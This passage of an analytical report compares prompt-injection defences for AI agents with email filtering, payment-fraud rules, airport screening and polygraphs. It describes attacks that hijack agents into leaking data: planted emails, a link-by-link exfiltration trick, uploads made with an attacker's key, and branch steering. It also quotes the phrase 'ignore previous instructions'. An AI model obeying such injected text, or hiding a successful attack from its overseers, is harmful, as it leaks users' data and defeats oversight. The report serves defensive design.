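| Withdraw the sending tool for this task | $0.01 | 95% | 1 in 95,000 |

Blocking is the most reliable response, but the whole task can fail if the agent needs the blocked text. Removing only the suspect passage leaves the rest of the message usable, but the attack still gets through if the detector picks the wrong passage. Asking users takes up their attention and works only if they can recognise the attack.

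Withdrawing a tool after an alarm can be the least disruptive response because many tasks don't need the tool. An assistant summarising unread mail can finish the job without being able to send anything, so the user notices a false alarm only when the task involves sending mail. However, a hijacked assistant can still write a misleading summary.

A system can use a separate threshold for each response. In this example, it would withdraw the sending tool once p passed 1 in 95,000 and block the message once p passed about 1 in 560, where the remaining risk outweighs the extra $0.09 that blocking costs. With a single threshold, it would either block too many harmless messages or leave the sending tool available too often.

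The system can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses how long to wait before acting on an intrusion alarm, and in its simulations a simple waiting rule did better than acting on the current probability alone. For an agent, the second piece of evidence might be an attempt to email a new address soon after reading a flagged message. Suppose this happens in half of hijacked tasks and 0.5% of harmless ones. If the two signals are independent, the chance that the flagged message is a real attack rises from 0.09% to about 8%. Waiting is safe only if the system can hold the email until it has decided.

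### When people have to review the alarms

Suppose a company receives a million messages a day, ten of them attacks, and its security team can review 100 alarms a day. At the medium threshold, the detector raises about 10,000 alarms a day, nine of them real. A team that reviews 100 at random will find an attack about once every 11 days. At the very high threshold, the detector raises about 14 alarms a day, four of them real, and the team can review them all. The very high threshold is therefore the best one here, although it cost three times as much as the medium one when blocking was automatic.

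The team could avoid most of this loss by reviewing the highest-scoring alarms first. It would then never reach the lowest-scoring ones, so its review capacity would set the threshold in practice.

In experiments, false alarms have had mixed effects on reviewers' performance. Roden (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, asked 51 people to sort alarms from a simulated intrusion detector. For one group 50% of the alarms were false, and for the other 96% were. The group with fewer false alarms worked 39% faster, and its precision was about 60% higher. But it found about 90% of the real attacks, while the other group found nearly all of them. The two groups were about equally good at dismissing false alarms.

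The drop in precision may therefore be mostly the base-rate effect again. If a reviewer escalates every real attack and 20% of false alarms, precision is 83% when 50 in 100 alarms are real. With the same error rates, it falls to 17% when only 4 in 100 are real.

The high detection rate in the second group is weak evidence that false alarms do no harm. That group saw few real attacks, and one event that every participant saw was deliberately obvious. The task was also short, and participants knew they were looking for attacks. Roden cites an earlier email experiment in which people were slowest and least accurate when malicious emails were rarest. Neither experiment tested a rate close to one real alarm in 1,100.

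Frequent prompts do seem to wear down users' attention. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 participants about their habits. Only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" to make the prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. These groups are small or self-selected, and most of the prompts concerned routine actions rather than suspected attacks.

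Careful reviewers can fail too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people checked AI agents' work. They ran tests and inspected the output, but often in ways that would not have exposed the hidden defects. They were about as confident on tasks where they found few defects as on tasks where they found many, so a deployer can't judge a review by the reviewer's confidence.

Sending more decisions to people can therefore make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which studies agents that write and run code, reports that safety was highest when the system referred only some actions to a reviewer, because each referral made the reviewer more likely to approve the next without thinking. An attacker could exploit this by sending many harmless messages that trigger alarms before the real attack.

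Approvals are also poor data for adjusting the threshold. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may come from habit or tiredness, so a system that raises its threshold whenever users approve flagged actions might be learning from their fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a more direct check, planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the user catches. A deployer could measure e by planting injections in the same way. If users catch only 5% of them instead of the 50% assumed above, the probability at which asking is worthwhile rises from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 250.

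## How do other screening systems handle rare, deliberate attacks?

Screening works best when the operator soon learns which attacks got through and can undo the damage. Email filters and card fraud checks largely meet both conditions. Airport checkpoints and employee polygraph tests meet neither, and there is little evidence that they reliably detect the people they are meant to catch.

### Email and malware filters

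Spam makes up a large share of all email, and even phishing is common. Microsoft counted 7.6 billion phishing emails in the second quarter of 2026, or about 84 million a day. A filter for such mail therefore avoids much of the base-rate problem. If 40% of incoming messages were unwanted (an invented figure), the hypothetical mail detector described earlier, whose alarms were almost all false, would be right about 98% of the times it flagged a message.

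Google said in 2023 that Gmail stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. These figures imply that up to about 15 million a day still arrived. The real number may be higher, because a provider can count only the misses it hears about. Users put up with this because most of what gets through is a nuisance they delete.

Filters can also move a doubtful message to a spam folder or a quarantine instead of delivering it to the inbox or rejecting it. The recipient or an administrator can retrieve the message, so a false alarm does little harm, and the provider can quarantine messages on much weaker evidence than it needs to reject them. This protection depends on the reader treating the spam folder differently from the inbox. A mail assistant with access to the whole mailbox may search both, in which case quarantine protects the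 user but not the assistant.

When recipients report a message, the email provider can look for others like it, block further copies and remove those it has already delivered. Suppose a campaign sends a million copies evenly over ten hours, and reports lead the provider to block it after two. By then 200,000 copies have arrived. If half are unread, the provider can remove them, so only 100,000 people see the message. Agents that open mail on arrival would have processed all 200,000. A deployer could recover some of this protection by making the agent wait an hour or two before reading mail from unknown senders, though this would slow its replies.

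Similarly, malware filters compare a file with known malicious ones, and may also run it in an isolated machine to see what it does. Attackers respond by altering each copy so it no longer matches, or by making the program wait until the test is over. The dormant triggers in the agent add-ons described earlier had the same effect, whether or not their writers intended it. An attacker can also buy the filter and privately test new versions of the malware against it.

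Fast updating works best against bulk campaigns, where reports from the first victims protect later targets. It does little against an attacker who writes one message for one company, because there are no earlier copies to match and any report comes after the attack has succeeded or failed.

### Card payments: a release threshold that depends on the stakes

Payment fraud is rare, like attacks on AI agents, but banks measure it far better. In the first half of 2023, according to The Paypers, a payments news site, fraud made up 0.015% of transactions with cards issued in the European Economic Area, or about 1 in 6,700. By value the share was 0.031%, so the average fraudulent card payment was about twice the size of the average card payment. For credit transfers, in which the payer's bank sends money directly to another account, fraud was 0.003% by number and 0.001% by value.

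European rules normally require strong customer authentication for online payments, which means the payer has to prove their identity in two independent ways, such as a password and a code sent to their phone. This stops some fraud, but it also makes some honest customers abandon their purchases. The rules therefore let a payment provider skip the extra check on payments it judges low-risk, if its measured fraud rate is low enough.

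The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) sets the ceilings. The third and fifth columns below show each ceiling multiplied by the largest payment it covers.

| Payments up to | Fraud ceiling, remote card payments | Fraud per payment of that size | Fraud ceiling, credit transfers | Fraud per payment of that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | €0.13 | 0.015% | €0.015 |
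| €250 | 0.06% | €0.15 | 0.01% | €0.025 |
| €500 | 0.01% | €0.05 | 0.005% | €0.025 |

From the lowest band to the highest, the fraud-rate ceiling for cards falls by a factor of 13 while the maximum payment grows by a factor of five. The fraud allowed on the largest payment is about 15 cents in the first two bands but only five cents in the top band. Above €500, this exemption isn't available at any fraud rate.

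This is like a release threshold for an agent that varies with the stakes, because a provider must qualify separately for each size of payment before it can take money without a second check. The regulation's chapter *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication* also sets conditions besides a low fraud rate. The payment must be within the limit for its band, and the provider's real-time analysis must find no warning signs, such as malware or an abnormal location. The measured fraud rate determines whether the provider may use the exemption at all, and a detector then screens each payment, much as an agent needs both a release threshold and an alarm threshold.

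*Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication* defines the fraud rate as the value of unauthorised or fraudulent remote transactions divided by the value of all remote transactions of that type. Fraud counts whether or not anyone recovers the money, so a provider can't lower its rate by getting refunds.

The European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, has confirmed that providers calculate the rate over a rolling 90 days. It allowed no grace period when the rules took effect on 14 September 2019, so a provider needed a fraud rate already below the ceiling to use the exemption that day. A provider whose rate stays above a ceiling for two quarters in a row must stop using the exemption for that band until the rate recovers.

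The European Banking Authority applies each fraud-rate ceiling to the provider's overall fraud rate for that type of payment, including payments that went through strong authentication. The person whose question led the Authority to explain this rule objected that few providers would then qualify for the larger amounts. Europe-wide figures partly support the objection. A provider with the average card fraud rate of 0.031% would qualify for the first two bands, but its rate would be about three times the ceiling for the third. That average includes payments in shops, where fraud is usually lower, so the typical online rate is probably higher.

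A limit on the overall fraud rate can also be too lenient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider handles €100 million of remote card payments in a quarter and exempts €20 million of them from authentication. The 0.06% ceiling allows €60,000 of fraud. If the authenticated €80 million has a fraud rate of 0.02%, or €16,000, the exempted payments can have €44,000 of fraud, a rate of 0.22%. The provider passes even though the fraud rate on its exempted payments is more than three times the ceiling. Similarly, an agent's average attack success rate can be low even if the agent is vulnerable on one task, so a deployer who copies this rule should measure the unchecked actions separately.

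Fraudsters have adapted to strong authentication. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) finds that it still works against the types of fraud it was designed for, but that criminals increasingly manipulate payers into making the payment themselves. Fraud across all kinds of payment was steady in 2024 at about 0.002% of value. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report* notes that fraudulent credit transfers rose by 24% that year to €2.5 billion, while card fraud rose by 4% to €1.3 billion. It adds that the large number of fraudulent card payments suggests some fraudsters may be exploiting exemptions from strong authentication.

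Among these systems, the closest parallel to prompt injection is payment fraud in which a fraudster tricks a customer into sending money. Strong authentication doesn't stop this fraud because it only verifies who is paying, and the real customer is paying with the correct password. A hijacked agent also acts with valid credentials and its user's real permissions, so stronger proof of the agent's identity would not stop prompt injection.

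### Airport screening and the effect of rarity on attention

US airports screened more than 1.8 million passengers a day in 2015, or about 650 million a year. If one of them carried a bomb, the base rate would be 1 in 650 million, thousands of times lower than the illustrative rate used for email. At a rate that low, nearly every bomb alarm is false. Checkpoints can tolerate false alarms because an officer usually resolves one in a few minutes by opening the bag. It is harder to keep officers alert for something most of them will never see.

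People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered images, similar to X-rays of luggage, for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

Later studies in other settings also found that people miss rare targets more often than common ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from Airport Scanner, a mobile game in which players search bags for 78 illegal items. When an item appeared more than 1% of the time, players found it in 92% of cases. They found the 30 rarest items, each of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time, in only 27% of cases. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger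 Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which newly trained airport screeners were better at spotting weapons when weapons were common.

People appear to miss more targets when targets are rare because they demand more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separated sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a target from a harmless item, from the criterion, which is how suspicious an item must look before the person reports it. When targets became rare, the criterion shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "nothing there", while sensitivity barely changed.

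A shift in the criterion is enough to explain the extra misses. Suppose harmless bags have suspicion scores that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and bags with a weapon have the same distribution with mean 2.5. If t is the score at which a screener calls for a search, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

miss rate = Φ(t − 2.5),

false positive rate = 1 − Φ(t).

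When the alarm threshold t is 1.25, the false positive and miss rates are both about 11%. If t drifts up to 2, the false positive rate falls to 2% and the miss rate rises to 31%, although the screener can still tell weapons from harmless items as well as before. Rarity leads screeners to raise their threshold without anyone deciding that they should. That would make sense if a miss and a false alarm were equally harmful, but a missed bomb does far more harm than an unnecessary search.

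Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people probably learn from it how rare targets are. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when weak results go unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Most of the experiments used a prevalence of 2% to 5%, far higher than at an airport.

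### Planting false threats

Many countries require a system called threat image projection to keep baggage screeners alert. Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that the X-ray machine inserts realistic images of threats into the pictures of passengers' bags during normal work. A message appears when the screener finds or misses a planted image. If the screener raises an alarm on a bag without one, a different message shows that no image was planted, and the bag may contain a real threat. Supervisors can use the results to see who needs more training.

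Planted threats may also improve detection of real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a T among Ls when only a tenth of the displays contained one. Adding 50 displays that always contained a T, followed by feedback, helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, while false alarms stayed at around 1%. In a harder version with two possible targets and more items, the share found rose from 68% to 76%. The researchers attribute the benefit mainly to participants' belief that targets were more common, and less to the feedback. This fits Caruso and colleagues' finding that feedback can also make matters worse by revealing how rare targets are.

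But the benefit was narrow. In another experiment, participants looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they found more Ts but no more Os. Eye tracking in a related experiment showed that participants looked first at items resembling the letter planted most often, which may explain why. A company that plants test injections to keep its reviewers alert would therefore have to vary them widely. If every planted attack contained "ignore previous instructions", reviewers might get better at finding that phrase but not at spotting a forged approval.

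Boredom doesn't affect language models, but a run of attacks may make them more cautious, as seems to have happened in the public email challenge. Testers should therefore place each test attack among many ordinary messages.

### What covert tests found at US airports

Planted images test only the person looking at the screen, while covert tests, in which investigators carry forbidden items through a checkpoint, test the whole system. WTVR's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015), a CNN report, describes the best-known result, in which undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security got banned items past the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) in 67 of 70 tests.

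Seventy tests are enough to show that a failure rate is very high, although confirming a very low one would take many more. If the checkpoints actually caught 12% of such items, a result this bad would occur only about one time in forty.

The department's inspector general, John Roth, described his office's latest tests to the Senate that September. The testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training, according to Roth (2015), in *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*. A trained attacker would presumably have done at least as well. The auditors ran tests at eight airports of different sizes, with consistent results. They found failures in equipment, procedures and people, and some layers of security were "simply missing". Replacing the scanners or retraining the staff would therefore have fixed only part of the problem.

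Later results are less precise because the government classifies them. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, cite an unnamed source who put the failure rate "in the ballpark" of 80%. That figure is too vague to show an improvement on 2015, especially as the tests may have differed. The public version of *Aviation Security*, a 2019 report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, leaves out the test results. The report found that the TSA had improved its covert testing but still needed to base its choice of tests more on risk and to address the vulnerabilities the tests exposed.

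Keeping a weakness secret from attackers can also keep it from the people who need to fix it, as happened in the most recent round of checkpoint tests. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the inspector general issued a new audit in November 2025, after undercover tests had revealed serious weaknesses. One concern was that scanners might not be good enough at finding threats in footwear to support a 2025 decision to let passengers keep their shoes on. The department classified a key finding as Top Secret and limited it to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. Nearly five months after the audit, the TSA had not sent the required response.

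Terrorists have looked for whatever the checkpoint did not cover. Roth's examples include explosives in a passenger's shoes, a plot to use liquid explosives, a bomb without metal parts and bombs inside printer cartridges sent as air cargo. Attackers also choose recruits who are unlikely to be detected. Intelligence agencies did not know 17 of the 19 hijackers of September 11, and al-Qaeda had recruited many of them for that reason. A screening rule based on past attackers would have rated them as harmless, just as a detector trained on known injections gives a low score to a new kind.

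With miss rates this high, the checkpoint's accuracy alone can't explain why successful attacks on aircraft are rare. Few people attempt them, and even a small chance of being caught may deter some would-be attackers. Other measures limit what an attacker can do once on board. Schneier, quoted in *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026), considers reinforced cockpit doors and passengers who know to fight back the most consequential improvements since 2001, though other experts give the checkpoint more credit. A locked cockpit door protects the controls even when the scanner has missed a hijacker's weapon, so its value doesn't depend on the scanner's detection rate.

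### Polygraph tests for employees

A polygraph records physical responses such as heart rate while a person answers questions, and an examiner uses them to judge whether the person is lying. Some US agencies use it to look for spies among their own staff. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) uses a hypothetical population of 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, to show why this is difficult. It assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. The committee considered this better than real polygraph screening could achieve.

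| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to avoid false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Spies as a share of those who fail | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Employees classified correctly | 84.0% | 99.5% |

The second threshold classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. An agency that trusted everyone without testing them would classify 99.9% correctly.

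Moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other. The committee concluded that both choices were unacceptable for the Department of Energy's laboratories, and that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees. It recommended that any agency that did use the polygraph treat a failed test as a reason to investigate further and never as grounds for action against the employee.

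A good second test would greatly change the result. If the agency used the first threshold and then gave the 1,606 people who failed a follow-up test with 90% detection and 1% false positives, about seven spies and 16 loyal employees would fail both, assuming the two tests made independent errors. Nearly a third of the remaining suspects would then be spies. The committee noted that no such follow-up test exists for the polygraph. Investigators must instead rely on slow background work, which is hard to do for 1,600 people.

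Spies can also prepare for a polygraph, because deliberate mental or physical effort can change every response it measures. In some laboratory studies, such countermeasures helped liars pass. The committee did not know how well they worked against trained examiners. It was most concerned about people who pose serious threats, because they have the strongest motive to learn countermeasures and the resources to do so. The example's count of eight spies caught is therefore a better estimate for amateurs than for a foreign intelligence service's best people.

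The committee still saw some value in the polygraph, because employees who believe it works may confess, or may decide against spying or even against applying for the job. But officials who trust it too much may relax other precautions, such as regular reinvestigation of staff. They get little evidence that they are wrong, because a spy who passes looks just like a loyal employee, perhaps for years.

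In 2006–2007, the Energy Department cut the number of employees covered by its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. It reserved the test for the most sensitive positions, which makes statistical sense if spies seek out those positions. At the first threshold's false positive rate of 16%, testing 20,000 people would wrongly implicate about 3,200, and testing 2,000 would implicate about 320. If all the spies were among the 2,000, the smaller programme would catch as many of them as the larger one.

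Medical screening has a similarly low base rate but no adversary. Breast screening finds about three or four cancers per 1,000 women, and radiologists miss a larger share of cancers when cancers are rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes an experiment that slipped 100 test cases, half of them with fairly subtle cancers, into a hospital's normal work over many months. Radiologists missed about 30% of these cancers, more than twice the rate when they read the same cases in a session where half the women had cancer. Clinics can compensate by adding a second reader, which worked at least as well as planting test cases in the experiment reported in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. They also follow a positive result with a more accurate test, such as a biopsy. Most importantly, tumours do not change their appearance because radiologists have learned to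 recognise them, so this year's detection rate is a reasonable forecast for next year. It would not be for spies, fraudsters or people who write prompt injections, because they can adapt.

### What carries over to agents

The payment rule is the most useful model for an agent that spends money. A deployer could let the agent make small payments without approval while measured fraud stays below a set rate, apply a lower fraud limit to larger payments, and require the user's approval above a fixed amount. The deployer would count every fraudulent payment, including those it later recovered, and withdraw the permission if the fraud rate rose.

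This only works with enough incidents to measure. The company with 10,000 mail assistants expected five compromises a year at a 0.2% attack success rate, or about one a quarter. If the rate doubled, it would expect two or three a quarter, which could easily happen by chance at the old rate. A provider with ten million users would expect about 1,250 a quarter and would notice a doubling within days if people reported the incidents. Small deployers will therefore have to rely on figures pooled by their provider, much as a small shop relies on its bank's fraud statistics.

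People report some harms more often than others. Cardholders can see a strange payment on their statement and will want the money back, but the victim of a leak may not notice it. Suppose an agent mishandles 0.1% of payments and 0.1% of confidential files. If people report 95% of the bad payments and 5% of the leaks, the measured rates are 0.095% and 0.005%. Under a ceiling of 0.01%, the agent would lose permission to make payments but keep permission to handle files, even though it mishandles both at the same rate.

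The table sorts some things a hijacked agent might do by how well this kind of feedback works.

| What the agent does | Can anyone undo it? | How would anyone find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Pays a false invoice | Often, if the bank hears in time | Someone checks the accounts or the real supplier complains |
| Deletes shared files | Yes, if there are backups | Someone looks for a file |
| Installs a malicious add-on | Partly, but it may have copied passwords first | A later scan, or misuse of the passwords |
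| Slants a summary | Yes, until someone acts on it | Someone reads the original |
| Sends a confidential file to a stranger | No | Possibly never |

For harms that nobody reports, covert tests are better evidence than complaints. A deployer can plant harmless injections in the live system, instructing the agent to send a made-up document to an address the deployer controls. Each message that arrives shows that the detector, the model and the permissions together failed to stop the attack under normal conditions. These tests measure only the kinds of attack that someone thought to plant. Testers also need a way to get the results to the engineers who can fix the weakness, and the TSA's latest audit lacked one.

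User reports carry over less well to AI agents. Email filters learn from people who open a bad message, recognise it and report it. When an agent reads the mail, the user may see only a summary and never learn that there was a bad message to report. The agent can forward suspicious messages to the provider, but these will mostly be attacks it has resisted, and a successful attack can include an instruction to report nothing. The provider would learn very little about successful attacks from these reports, so it also needs a record of what the agent read and did that the agent cannot alter.

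Unlike polygraph examiners, companies that deploy agents can often run a more accurate second check. If a message requests payment to a new account, the company can call the supplier on a number it already has. The call takes a few minutes, and its accuracy doesn't depend on how convincing the message was. This kind of check is impractical for every message the agent reads, but it is practical for the few actions that move money or data.

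The check must also come before the action when the harm is permanent. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent card payment weeks later, and relying on a 90-day fraud rate makes sense only if the losses in that period are bearable. If an agent sends out a customer list, the company can block the recipient's address and change its passwords, but the recipient still has the list. The company may also have no reason to investigate, because its own copy is unchanged.

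## When should a deployer limit the agent's permissions instead of relying on a low failure rate?

A deployer should limit permissions when one successful attack could do serious, irreversible harm, or when the limit prevents more loss than it causes by forcing work to be abandoned. A low failure rate is usually enough for actions that are easy to reverse and whose failures people notice. Security specialists disagree about whether to rely on a low failure rate beyond those cases, and how much.

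### Zero tolerance and risk pricing

Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", has argued since 2022 that "a solution that works 99% of the time is no good" (quoted in ArnoldIT, *Let Technology Solve the Problem*, 2022). Attackers will look for the remaining 1% and, once they find it, can send nothing else. Willison wanted to be confident that he could secure software against prompt injection before shipping it (*I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, 2022). He also rejected using a second model to catch attacks on the first (*You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI*, 2022).

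In September 2025, The Economist proposed that AI developers plan for tolerances and redundancy, much as Victorian engineers overbuilt because they could not trust their iron. Willison (2025), in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, mostly agreed with this approach for building software on language models but not for securing it, because attackers, unlike bad iron, look for the weak points.

Other specialists treat injection as a risk to reduce and budget for, as banks treat fraud. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like online scams, will probably never be fully solved, and aims to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. Schneier (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that prevention is impossible in the general case, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. The best argument for this approach is that organisations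 already live with imperfect security. Employees fall for phishing, and European payment rules tolerate fraud below a ceiling. An organisation that refuses to use an agent also gives up its benefits.

We can test both positions on the company with 10,000 mail assistants. It receives 2,500 attacks a year, and 0.2% of them succeed. Suppose the company saves $1 million a year by letting the assistants send mail on their own instead of only writing drafts. All the amounts are invented.

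| Average loss per compromise | Expected loss a year at s = 0.2% | Sending pays if s is below |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $10,000 | 20% |
| $20,000 | $100,000 | 2% |
| $2 million | $10 million | 0.02% |

A literal zero-tolerance rule would be a poor choice in the top row, where the company would give up $1 million to avoid losing $10,000. Willison has since narrowed the rule. The June 2026 advice is against deploying systems in which an injection could do irreversible damage, and a $2,000 loss seldom fits that description.

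At $20,000 per compromise, the benefit of letting the assistants send exceeds the expected loss, and this holds even if the estimate of s is somewhat off. Adding the ten practised attackers from the earlier example raises compromises from 5 to 14 and the expected loss to $280,000. A shared payload is a bigger problem, because one that hijacked half the assistants would cost $100 million, and even a 1% annual chance of that would cancel the benefit.

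In the bottom row, both positions rule out an agent that obeys 0.2% of attacks. They differ on a better agent, with s measured at 0.01%. Its expected loss is $500,000, so pricing would allow it, but zero tolerance would not, because nobody can show that future attackers will do no better than the testers did. Zero tolerance has the stronger case here, because Claude Opus 5's measured rate rose more than a hundredfold against a stronger attacker, and anything more than a doubling would make this deployment a loss. If the losses were small and recoverable, the company would have time to notice the higher rate and respond. With a $2 million loss, it might not learn that its estimate was wrong until the loss happened.

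The choice is rarely between full permission and none. If a limit removes a share r of the expected loss and prevents work worth V a year, it pays when

N × b × s × L × r > V.

Suppose the company lets assistants send mail only to addresses that staff have written to before. This limit costs $100,000 in lost convenience and removes 90% of the expected loss. At $20,000 per compromise, it saves $90,000, slightly less than it costs. With the ten practised attackers, it saves $252,000. At $2 million per compromise, it saves at least $9 million. A deployer who is unsure of s should therefore use a pessimistic value in this formula, and will often find a narrow limit worthwhile even where a complete ban isn't.

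### Keeping three capabilities apart

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: the agent can read private data, process content that an attacker could have written, and communicate with the outside. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of attack, however persuasive the injection is. Willison thinks outward communication is usually the easiest to remove.

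Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change things or communicate externally

Under Meta's Rule of Two, an agent must not run without supervision, such as a person approving its actions, if its task requires it to process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally. Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical assistant, Email-Bot, which receives a spam message containing an instruction to forward the user's private mail. The deployer can limit any one of the three capabilities. If the bot reads only mail from trusted senders, it never sees the instruction. If it runs in a test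 environment, it has no sensitive data to expose. If it keeps access to both untrusted and private mail, it can be restricted to writing to trusted recipients, or a person can check each draft.

Limiting permissions guarantees less than it may appear to. OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email that made a browser agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. A chief executive is surely a trusted recipient, so a restriction on addresses would have let the letter through. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) raised a related objection to Meta's Rule of Two, that an agent that processes untrusted input and can change state can do harm even without access to private data. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to ordinary precautions, such as giving an agent only the access it needs.

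Developers also have to find every way data can leave. Claude's chat assistant could open only web addresses that came from the user, a search result or a page it had already fetched. Willison describes how Ayush Paul got around this restriction by building a site with a separate link for each letter and telling the assistant to spell out the user's name by following the links. The user's name, home city and employer then appeared in the site's logs. In another case, Claude Cowork could contact only approved domains, which included Anthropic's own. Researchers planted an instruction to upload the user's files there with the attacker's access key, so the files arrived in the attacker's account.

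A permission limit can also fail, but its flaws can be fixed like ordinary software bugs. Anthropic stopped letting the tool follow links in fetched pages, which blocks Paul's route whatever the attacker writes. Training a model to resist one phrasing, by contrast, doesn't ensure that it will resist another.

OpenAI released Lockdown Mode in June 2026 for people at higher risk. It restricts the network requests that could carry data out of ChatGPT, and the restriction doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode is not meant for everyone because users lose some functions.

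Neither Willison nor Meta measured how many tasks these rules would prevent. The closest evidence is in *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), which tested Tool Filter, a defence that restricts which tools an agent may use. In AgentDojo, Tool Filter cut attack success from 62.5% to 3.4%, but it also cut ordinary task completion from 86.0% to 34.5%. In AgentDyn, whose open-ended tasks require the agent to plan based on what it finds, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed no ordinary tasks.

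### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, tries to let an agent keep its tools while preventing an attacker from influencing how it uses them. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's two models and the interpreter that connects them. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send the budget to the address in Alice's last email.

1. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan: find the email, extract the address, find the budget, send it.
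2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
3. The interpreter records that the address came from an email, and checks a security policy before it sends anything.

If the email also contains an instruction to forward tax documents, the assistant won't forward them, because text in an email can't add a step to the plan. Researchers call this control-flow integrity. The email can still supply a false address, and then only the policy prevents the leak. A policy that forbids sending the budget to any address found in an email would block both the attack and the user's legitimate request.

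*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains why CaMeL is stricter than a sandbox, which limits an agent's access to the rest of the system. If a sandbox permits email, a hijacked agent can send secrets in a plausible message, but CaMeL can block that message because of where its data came from. The paper also points out that CaMeL writes its plans in a form of Python, whose flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance where information will flow.

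Policies are harder to write for agents that operate a screen. A policy can check the recipient of a command to send email, but a click's coordinates don't show what the click will do. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design by having the planner write a program with branches for whatever the screen might show. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. An attacker can't add a branch but can trick the agent into taking the wrong one, which the paper calls branch steering. When Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, the agent clicked through to the attacker's site while following its plan exactly. Branch steering defeated both of the cross-checks they tried.

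The defence also reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence, the agent completed 28% on the first try with it and 57% within five tries. The higher figure applies only if somebody can tell which of the five attempts succeeded.

In *Secure-CUA*, Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) found another weakness in this version of CaMeL. They planted content that made the agent downvote a different post from the one the user wanted to upvote in four of five runs. Their own system plans one action at a time. It hides the untrusted parts of the screen from the planner, which commits to a short program before an isolated model reads them. If a user wants a customer review copied into a product's description field, the program specifies which field to fill and leaves a slot for the text. The system will type any instructions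 in the review into the description.

The next table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed and the share of attacks that succeeded, without and with each design. Du and colleagues produced the results for AgentDojo, AgentDyn and DTap (a large test suite covering 14 kinds of work). Choudhary and colleagues produced the WebArena results, using 400 tasks on simulated websites and averaging across three models.

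| Design | Test | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | 86.0% → 42.5% | 62.5% → 0.2% |
| CaMeL | AgentDyn | 68.3% → 0.0% | 53.7% → 0.2% |
| CaMeL | DTap | 80.7% → 68.7% | 38.7% → 28.4% |
| CaMeL for computer use | WebArena | 55.1% → 13.2% | not measured |
| Secure-CUA | WebArena | 55.1% → 53.6% | not measured |
| RATION | AgentDojo | 86.0% → 83.6% | 62.5% → 0.0% |
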